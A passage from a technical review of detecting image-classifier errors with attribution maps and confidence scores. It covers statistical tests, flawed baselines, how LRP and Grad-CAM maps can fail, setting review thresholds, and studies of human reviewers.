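The distance was informative by itself, but adding it made the combined detector worse. An ideal detector could ignore an unhelpful input, so the drop in performance is at least partly due to how the detector was fitted. The fitting set contained only 76 mistakes, and Gogulapati notes that logistic regression, the method used, optimises the predicted probabilities rather than the ranking. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the added signal is uninformative. The study also used only one trained network.

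Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, got better results from a more selective distance. They remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most, because the softmax score already reflects much of that variation. They then measure how far the remainder lies from those of correctly classified training images with the same label. They convert both signals to percentiles, $s_m$ for the softmax score and $s_r$ for the distance, and combine them with one weight *w*:

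$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Setting *w* to 1 restores the softmax ranking, so a poor second signal can do little harm if the weight is chosen well. Across 385 combinations of network and changed test images, the combined score matched or beat the AUROC of the softmax score alone in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were larger where the softmax score was weaker. Of two versions of the same transformer, the one with the weaker softmax score gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08.

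Shin and Kim also show that testing a score on its own can be misleading. Comparing an image's features only with those of the predicted class, instead of all classes, raised the distance score's AUROC by as much as 5.6 percentage points, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points after they added the softmax score. A map's distance from its class average could also lose most of its value when combined with softmax. But comparing within the class still helped on some unusual photographs, so checking whether a map is typical of its class may be most useful where the images have changed.

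A small gain in AUROC should be reported with a confidence interval. With 100 mistakes among 1,000 images, an AUROC of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.04, too large to establish a gain of 0.01. A paired bootstrap is more sensitive because it compares both detectors on the same easy and hard images. It draws 1,000 images from the test set with replacement, computes the difference between the two AUROCs, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. Kalita and Singh also resample the networks and training runs, which matters if the claim is meant to hold beyond one network.

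The same caution applies at a fixed coverage. Suppose the confidence detector catches 70 of the 100 mistakes with 200 flags, and adding the map raises this to 76. The selective risk falls from 3.75% to 3%. If 66 of the mistakes are caught by both detectors, the confidence detector alone catches 4 and the combined detector alone catches 10. The improvement then depends on these 14 images. If each was equally likely to be caught by either detector, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time.

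### A large gain over a weak baseline

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. The method treats the activations at five depths of a ResNet-50 as signals, computes frequency and other summaries of them, and trains a second network to predict mistakes from these summaries. It does not use attribution maps, but a detector trained on them would face the same tests. On CIFAR-10, Arunan's method had an AUROC of 0.790 ± 0.253 over three training runs, while the maximum softmax probability scored 0.505 and most other baselines scored between 0.50 and 0.56.

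The baseline should raise suspicion first. The classifier was 94% accurate, and published results for similar accuracy are far higher.

| Study | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC of the softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 95.0% | 0.93 |
| Gogulapati | 92.9% | 0.923 |
| Kalita and Singh, four networks with fixed features | 84–88% | 0.883 |
| Arunan | 94% | 0.505 |

Arunan attributes the low baselines to ordinary mistakes being harder to detect than unfamiliar images, but the other studies in the table also tested ordinary mistakes. A value of 0.505 would mean that the network's confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. An error in the evaluation seems more likely, such as matching scores with the wrong images, but mismatched scores would not easily explain why Mahalanobis distance scored 0.327, well below chance.

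The average of 0.790 is clearly below the normal baseline of about 0.92 or 0.93. The three individual runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962. Only the third beats the published softmax results, and a detector that gave every image the same score would match the second. The ± 0.253 is the spread between runs. The usual 95% interval for their average extends 0.63 in each direction, so it easily includes 0.5.

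Even the results of the two good runs are uncertain. The detector's training examples and the reported AUROC both come from mistakes in what the paper calls the validation set, and the paper describes no split between training and test images. If they overlapped, the detector could have memorised some of the test images.

The evidence for the underlying idea is weak too. Arunan measured how much the frequencies changed from one layer to the next, which averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones. With 10,000 images the difference was statistically significant, but the reported effect size of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.55 if both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Removing the main frequency analysis from the detector raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958. That 0.05 difference is weak evidence, because the comparison used one seed and results differ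 by up to 0.46 between seeds.

The internal activations may still contain useful information about failure. To show that they do, a study would need a softmax baseline that performs close to its published value, separate test images, more training runs, and a detector that combines the activations with softmax confidence.

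## When the map does not reflect what the network did

Comparing a map-based score with the network's confidence can show that the score adds nothing, but not why. One possible reason is that the map poorly reflects how the network reached its label. This happens in several known ways, and researchers can check for each before building a detector.

### Maps that barely depend on the later layers

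LRP often gives nearly the same map for two different classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace this to the propagation rules. Their proof covers the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches one whose columns all point in the same direction. Almost any starting relevance at the output then produces the same pattern at the input, differing only in scale.

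Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The table gives the share of relevance on the first neuron when all of it starts at class A or at class B.

| Layers passed | Starting at class A | Starting at class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
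| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

In a real network, these percentages depend on the image's activations, so different images still get different maps. But the choice of class and the weights that led to it have almost no effect on the map.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two sets of random values, passed both back through the earlier layers and compared the results. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match apart from scale, reached at least 0.99 for most of the rules, including alpha-beta with the usual α = 2. The exceptions were the plain proportional rule and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative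 relevance mix.

Such a map cannot expose a mistake made in the later layers. If the early layers respond normally to the shadowed ape's head but the last layers turn those features into "bear" instead of "ape", the map marks the head as it would for a correct answer. A score based on the map might still do better than chance because it measures clutter in the photograph, so it needs to be compared with the random-weight baseline. The test with random relevance needs no labels and takes two backward passes per image. If the two maps match, they contain almost no information about the layers above the starting point.

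Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because the common image datasets show only one class of object per picture, so a map that marks the object looks right whichever label it was computed for.

Combining LRP rules helps in some networks. With the plain proportional rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers, the maps respond to those layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions, while the detail within each region stays the same. Combined rules do not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Contrastive LRP does not solve it either, because the maps it compares have already lost most of their information about the later layers.

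### What randomising the weights can show

A common check replaces the network's weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and tests whether the map changes. Many LRP variants do badly on it. Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the check is a poor way to rank attribution methods.

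The first objection concerns SSIM, the usual measure of change, which compares two pictures patch by patch. Unrelated patches score close to zero, so a method that produced pure noise would appear highly sensitive to the new weights. Gradient maps are noisy and do well on this check. However, several LRP variants did much better than gradients in a test that replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies.

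The researchers also show that a partly randomised network keeps much of its old behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, whatever its weights. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. The paper proves that when one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making both contributions positive and the less active group's contribution larger. Skip connections preserve even more of the old behaviour. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the LRP map hardly changed. A faithful map should behave this way, because the new logits remained strongly correlated with the old ones.

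Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a pass-or-fail test of whether the weights affect the map at all. Their objections do not apply to two of Sixt and colleagues' results, because comparing maps for different classes and passing down random relevance both use the trained weights. Binder and colleagues' defence of LRP also does little to support using it to detect failures. If a faithful map mainly reflects what the lower layers respond to, it will contain little information about mistakes made in higher layers.

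The random-weight baseline for failure scores avoids the problem with noise because it compares AUROCs instead of pictures. A map of pure noise gives an AUROC of about 0.5 with either trained or random weights.

### A map that passes but misses the errors

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, give an example of how little passing the randomisation test guarantees. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed because randomising the final layer changed them almost completely. The correlation between old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

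The failure score was the share of the map inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues also fitted a detector on confidence with and without the map score, a comparison that the earlier map studies lacked. Their confidence signals were the margin above the decision threshold and the agreement between an image and its mirror image. The table gives AUROCs for the convolutional network on the findings it reported as present.

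| Site | Map score | Margin | Change from adding the map to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm, like a correct diagnosis, rests on strong evidence in the chest.

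The map score made the detector worse in Hanoi because its relationship with errors had reversed. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with such maps were more often right. The class confound probably explains much of the reversal, since the two sites had different mixes of diseases and the score was close to chance within single diseases at both.

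The map helped with diseases the network had missed only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new site. It then raised AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new site. The study did not test LRP, and a different summary of the map might do better.

### Maps that move while the prediction stays the same

Many methods explain a logit, but the prediction depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose we add the same amount *t* to the logit of every class, where *t* may depend on the image. The probabilities do not change, but the gradient of each logit can:

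$$p'_c = \frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_i e^{z_i}} = p_c$$

$$\frac{\partial z'_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial t}{\partial x}$$

If *t* is the same for every image, its gradient is zero and a gradient map does not change. If *t* varies with the image, the map can change in any way. For example, an image could have two pixels, both with a value of 1, and *t* could be four times the value of the second pixel.

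| Gradient | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ape" logit | 3 | 1 |
| "Bear" logit | 1 | 2 |
| "Ape" logit plus *t* | 3 | 5 |
| "Bear" logit plus *t* | 1 | 6 |
| "Ape" minus "bear", with or without *t* | 2 | −1 |

With no biases, the logits rise from 4 and 3 to 8 and 7, but the probability of "ape" stays at 0.73. The strongest pixel in the map for "ape" changes from the first to the second.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) altered a VGG-19 by adding the same quantity to every class's pre-softmax score. That quantity was ten times the summed activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities stayed exactly the same, but Grad-CAM marked the top left corner for a football, a maze and a dog alike. Maps computed from the softmax probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the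 fault, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

A detector would classify every map from this network as compact and typical, so it would pass every image. A case this extreme probably requires tampering, but Lerma and Lucas note that a shift could also arise by accident, since training does nothing to prevent one. To check for this, researchers can subtract the average logit from every logit before computing a gradient map, which cancels *t* exactly. If the failure score's AUROC changes, the score depended on something that does not affect the probabilities. That information could still help detect unfamiliar images, but a detector can measure the overall level of the logits without a map.

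Retraining a network can also change its attribution maps. In *Fact or Artifact?*, Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish El Niño from La Niña using maps of sea surface temperature. Networks with identical settings and perfect accuracy produced two quite different average LRP maps, depending on their random starting weights. In a second task, one square in an artificial image determined the class and another was irrelevant. A plain network classified every image correctly, but only 7% of its relevance fell on the two squares, split almost equally between them. Adding a penalty on large weights raised this to 92%, nearly all on the square that determined the class. The plain network's correct answers would therefore have failed a compactness test. A class average computed for one network may also not suit that network after retraining.

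### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Sometimes the map is accurate and the fault lies in what the classifier learned. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes a classifier trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag crediting the photographer, and LRP showed that the classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image features. A neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead.

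A tagged horse gets the right label, but its map is odd because it marks a corner instead of the animal. A detector of atypical maps would raise a false alarm. The Ferrari gets the wrong label, but its map should look much like the tagged horse's. No threshold on typicality can separate the two, because the classifier used the same evidence in both. If most horse pictures had tags, relevance would typically fall in the corner, and the detector would accept both images.

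The researchers also developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which computes LRP maps for many images of a class and groups similar ones. For "horse" it found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also showed that the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the borders added to make the photographs square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye.

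Once a person recognises that a group of maps shows a shortcut, a detector can flag every new image whose map belongs to that group. This would flag the Ferrari, but also many correctly labelled horses. Covering the tag and running the classifier again would help to separate them, because the classifier should go back to labelling the Ferrari as a car.

Finding the groups is harder when the data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting shortcuts when the misleading cue almost always matched the class. Most of these methods require knowing which images break the pattern, so Delzer and Bender tested them with both the true groups and groups found by SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. The researchers know of no broadly suitable alternative except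 labelling images by hand.

The shortage of images in which the cue and the class disagree also affects failure detectors. If a cue matches the class in 98% of 500 validation images, only ten images lack that match. The shortcut causes errors on those ten, which are too few to train or test a detector.

### Whether an unstable map predicts an error

Small changes to an image can alter its map even when the label stays the same. *EvalAttAI* (2023) calls the size of the map's change its sensitivity, and cautions that a map with low sensitivity may not mark the pixels that matter to the network. Zimmermann and Loho's results for VGG-16 in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) illustrate this. SplitLRP is their variant of LRP, and LayerCAM is related to Grad-CAM. The removal test deletes the highest-ranked parts of the image first, and a lower score is better.

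| Method | Sensitivity | Removal test | Highest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.28 | 5.17 | 87% |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.52 | 3.19 | 68% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.07 | 4.84 | 80% |
| LayerCAM | 2.66 | 2.79 | 80% |
| Random map | not given | 3.57 | 46% |

SplitLRP's maps were the steadiest and usually highlighted the object, but they did worse than a random map on the removal test. LayerCAM's maps were the least steady but did best on that test.

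Some variation between maps comes from the attribution method rather than the network. *SAM* (2020) shows that LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, gives a different map when run with another random seed. Repeating the method on an unchanged image would measure this variation. *Is your explanation stable?* (Ji, 2022) proposes a statistical test based on medians that makes maps steadier, but a detector that relied on instability would lose some of its signal.

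Dropout can be used to vary the network instead of the image. In *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty*, Fischer and Schneider (2020) ran a VGG-16 100 times on each image, switching off random neurons and computing an LRP map each time. They then calculated each pixel's mean relevance μ and standard deviation σ across the maps. The ratio μ/σ is high where relevance is reliably large, and the product μσ, which they call confusion, is high where relevance is large but uncertain. A pixel with μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 has a ratio of 9 and a confusion of 0.09, while a pixel with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3 has a ratio of about 1.7 and a confusion of 0.15.

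In the published examples, relevance was high on animals' faces and uncertainty was high on their legs and bodies, which similar species share. This pattern is plausible, but Fischer and Schneider did not test whether maps were more uncertain when the label was wrong. They also used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. VGG-16 normally has dropout only in its fully connected layers, near the output, so this rule may have suppressed much of the variation they wanted to measure.

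There is no good evidence here that an unstable map predicts an error. ThirdEye's change score provides none, because its published formula tracks only the map's average value. The closest careful test, by Kalita and Singh, examined unstable predictions instead of unstable maps. On clean images, how often a high-confidence label survived small changes was almost useless for finding mistakes. They prove that a label can change only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the size of the overall change in the logits, so label changes partly duplicate the information in the gap. Maps can change even when the logits do not, so their instability could contain separate information about errors, but it could equally come from noise in the attribution method.

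## Setting a threshold and passing flagged images to a person

A failure score only ranks images, so an operator has to choose a threshold and a person has to check the images that score above it. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is, how much work a review takes and how often the reviewer is right.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose at first that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If a missed error costs $C_m$ and a review costs $C_r$, then flagging an image with probability *p* of being wrong saves $pC_m$ on average. It is worth flagging when

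$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_m}$$

If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, the operator should flag every image with more than a 10% chance of failure. This is a version of Chow's rule, which *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes as the special case in which whoever receives the image is always right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule does not need exact probabilities. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the system keeps any label with a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

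To set a threshold on a map's entropy, the operator can try several values on held-out images (labelled images used to train neither the classifier nor the detector) and add up the costs for each. The operator cannot compare entropy directly with 10% because it is not a probability. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 images with 100 errors, where a review costs 1 and a missed error costs 10.

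| Images flagged | Errors among them | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 200 | 70 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 400 | 88 | 400 | 120 | 520 |

Flagging 200 images gives the lowest total cost, because the next 200 contain only 18 errors, or 9%, just below the break-even point. If a missed error cost 20, flagging 400 would give the lowest total. The lowest total on the held-out images is probably a slight underestimate, because the operator chose the threshold to suit those images. A fair estimate needs another set of images.

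In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used this kind of search to set a threshold on softmax confidence for a ResNet-34. They tried 19 values on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs and treated keeping a wrong label and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. The best threshold, 0.55, gave the right decision for 80.8% of images. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 both gave 80.6%, so the exact value made little difference within this range.

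### Resetting the threshold

A threshold can stop working even if the score still ranks images well. Suppose a new camera raises the entropy of every map by 0.3. The order of the images stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but more images now exceed the old threshold.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found this with a system that reads mammograms and decides which women to recall for further tests. They set its threshold on images from around 2016, then ran it at two London screening services from late 2023 without affecting anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images.

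After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the system's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. They had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the human reader, whose rate was now 4.7% at both services, so one adjustment was not enough for the second service. The system's recall rate also depended on the machine. In the older data, it was 10.9% for women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% for those scanned on the older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that giving each device its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

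These systems look for cancer rather than classifier errors, but a failure score has the same weakness. The share of images flagged is a useful early warning because it needs no labels. But a rise may also mean that the classifier is making more mistakes, in which case raising the threshold would let more of them through. To find out which has happened, the operator can label a random sample of recent images, including some that the detector did not flag.

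A new threshold is also needed after a change to the network or the attribution method, since either change can alter how compact the maps are. If the score has started to rank images wrongly, a new threshold cannot fix it, and the detector needs refitting with new labelled images, as in the chest X-ray study described earlier.

### The running cost of a map

The confidence score takes almost no extra time because the network computes it anyway. At the speeds Otsuki and colleagues measured for LRP on a ResNet, labelling a million images one after another would take about 1.3 hours, or about 11.3 hours with a map for each image. Grad-CAM should be faster, but extremal perturbation, which Nguyen and colleagues also tested, should be much slower because it searches for the pixels that maximise the score of the target class and repeats the search for four sizes of region.

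An operator could save time by mapping only the images with low confidence. If these were a fifth of all images, the average extra time would fall from 36 milliseconds to about 7. But the network's confident mistakes, which checking confidence alone would miss, would then never get a map.

If a person checks the flagged images, the review takes far longer than computing the maps. Nguyen and colleagues told participants in their study to allow about 50 minutes for an introduction and 45 questions, or roughly a minute per image. At that rate, reviewing 200 flagged images would take more than three hours, while mapping all 1,000 would take 36 seconds. Mapping would therefore save time overall if it prevented a few needless reviews. The delay from computing a map matters more in uses such as driving, where the system has to respond at once.

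### Judging labels with and without a map

Reviewers could also use the map themselves. In a study of 320 members of the public, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this helps. About half the participants judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. In each of 30 test questions, participants saw an image with the ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

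One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the picture (its "nearest neighbours"). Another group saw a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a picture without using the classifier. The table shows how often people judged unaltered photographs correctly.

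| Shown with the label | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.62% | 60.80% | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 59.38% | 77.85% | 39.47% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.67% | 60.31% | 79.03% | 32.48% |
| Salient-object map | 83.77% | 60.42% | 71.17% | 46.18% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% | 79.56% | 33.01% |

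On wrongly labelled ImageNet images, Grad-CAM did slightly worse than confidence alone and nearest neighbours did slightly better. Each figure rests on roughly 300 judgements and has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. The salient-object map did as well as Grad-CAM, although it contained no information about the classifier. On wrongly labelled dog images, every method caught fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than random guessing.

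Nguyen and colleagues explain that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Nearest neighbours can instead show how the input differs from the predicted class. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours were real lorikeets, which had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. This works less well for dogs, because the neighbours may belong to a breed that looks almost identical.

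Heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers weighted the images by how common each type is in ImageNet. People with heatmaps then made the right decision up to 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people with confidence alone and 80.8% for the threshold of 0.55 without a person. However, the figures for people leave out some ranges of confidence that the threshold's figure includes. On the same mix of images, the threshold would score about 84% if it were right on half of the images with middling confidence. Much of the gain from Grad-CAM also came from images that a good detector would seldom flag, because the network had labelled them correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 98% of those labels with Grad-CAM and 92% without it.

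For wrongly labelled ImageNet images, the results also depended on the network's confidence.

| Network's confidence in the wrong label | Confidence only | Grad-CAM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 78.6% | 77.6% | 88.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 59.2% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 or above | 43.2% | 40.2% | 44.8% |

This is a problem for map-based detectors, whose main purpose is to find confident mistakes. Even if the detector flagged such a mistake, a reviewer with a Grad-CAM map would accept the wrong label about 60% of the time. Every group saw the high confidence score, which may have persuaded some participants. Hiding the score might help, but the study did not test this.

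### Where maps have helped people

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Of the 47 that compared people's performance with and without maps, 55% found that maps helped, 70% found no effect and 30% found that they made performance worse. The figures overlap because one study can report several results. A small benefit in one condition also counts the same as a large overall benefit, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

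Maps helped people most consistently when they had to discover a bias in the network. Maps did not help people understand why a network misclassified certain images. When people had to judge the image itself, as a reviewer does, maps usually helped only when the network was right. Müller also found that maps can make people agree with a network more often without making them more accurate.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, show how much the usefulness of attribution maps depends on the task. Participants studied example images with a network's predictions, then predicted its output for new images without seeing maps. One network classified huskies and wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people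 who had seen no maps. Some maps also helped people predict how a network classified two families of leaves.

The third network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the test images. None of the six attribution methods helped significantly. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image influenced the network but not which feature of that part mattered. Both foxes have ears in the same place, so marking the ears does not reveal what about them caused the error. In contrast, marking the snow behind a husky reveals the bias.

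Maps may therefore be more useful for studying a network before anyone relies on it than for checking single images afterwards. Even then, some shortcuts are hard to see. Delzer and Bender note that a heatmap cannot easily separate overlapping features, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Grouping maps from a deeper layer, where such features are better separated, can expose these shortcuts.

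In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) asked 139 people whether a network had classified photographs correctly. When the network was wrong, people recognised this 41.7% of the time with LRP, 42.1% with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with confidence scores. People using SHAP, another attribution method, recognised 78.1% of errors but also rejected about two thirds of correct predictions. An important difference from a reviewer's task is that participants saw the true label and not the network's prediction.

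A newer trial without attribution maps found a similar bias towards agreement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a system would pass to a person. One way of showing people the model's output raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

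*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is more positive, as its title indicates. It also describes anomaly heatmaps, which come from systems that learn to find anomalies without labels. A map of what is unusual in a picture might suit a reviewer better than a map of the evidence for a label that may be wrong.

### Reviewing 200 flagged images

In the earlier example, the detector flags 200 of 1,000 images, and the network has mislabelled 70 of those 200. If the ImageNet rates from Nguyen and colleagues carry over, the reviewers would get the following results.

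| Shown to the reviewer | Errors caught, of 70 | Correct labels rejected, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 43 | 19 |
| Grad-CAM | 42 | 14 |
| Nearest neighbours | 44 | 14 |

With Grad-CAM, the reviewer would accept 28 wrong labels. The detector missed another 30, so 58 of the 100 errors would remain. At the rates for dogs, a reviewer with Grad-CAM would catch only 28 errors and would reject 29 correct labels. The real rates could differ from both sets of rates because the study chose its images by confidence instead of by a failure score. Also, half of the study's unaltered images had wrong labels, compared with 35% in this example.

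A fallible reviewer also changes the best threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points that include the reviewer's error rate as well as the cost of review. In the example, let *s* be the share of wrong labels the reviewer catches, *f* the share of correct labels the reviewer rejects, and $C_w$ the cost of rejecting a correct label. A review is then worthwhile when

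$$p > \frac{C_r + f C_w}{s C_m + f C_w}$$

With the Grad-CAM rates, *s* is 0.594 and *f* is 0.109. If rejecting a correct label costs 5 and the other costs stay the same, the break-even probability rises from 10% to 24%. The total cost is about 830 for 100 flags and 855 for 200, so the cheapest option in the table is now to flag 100 images instead of 200. Flagging 400 costs about 1,047, more than the 1,000 for reviewing nothing. Before choosing a threshold, an operator can measure *s* and *f* by mixing images with known labels into the reviewers' queue.
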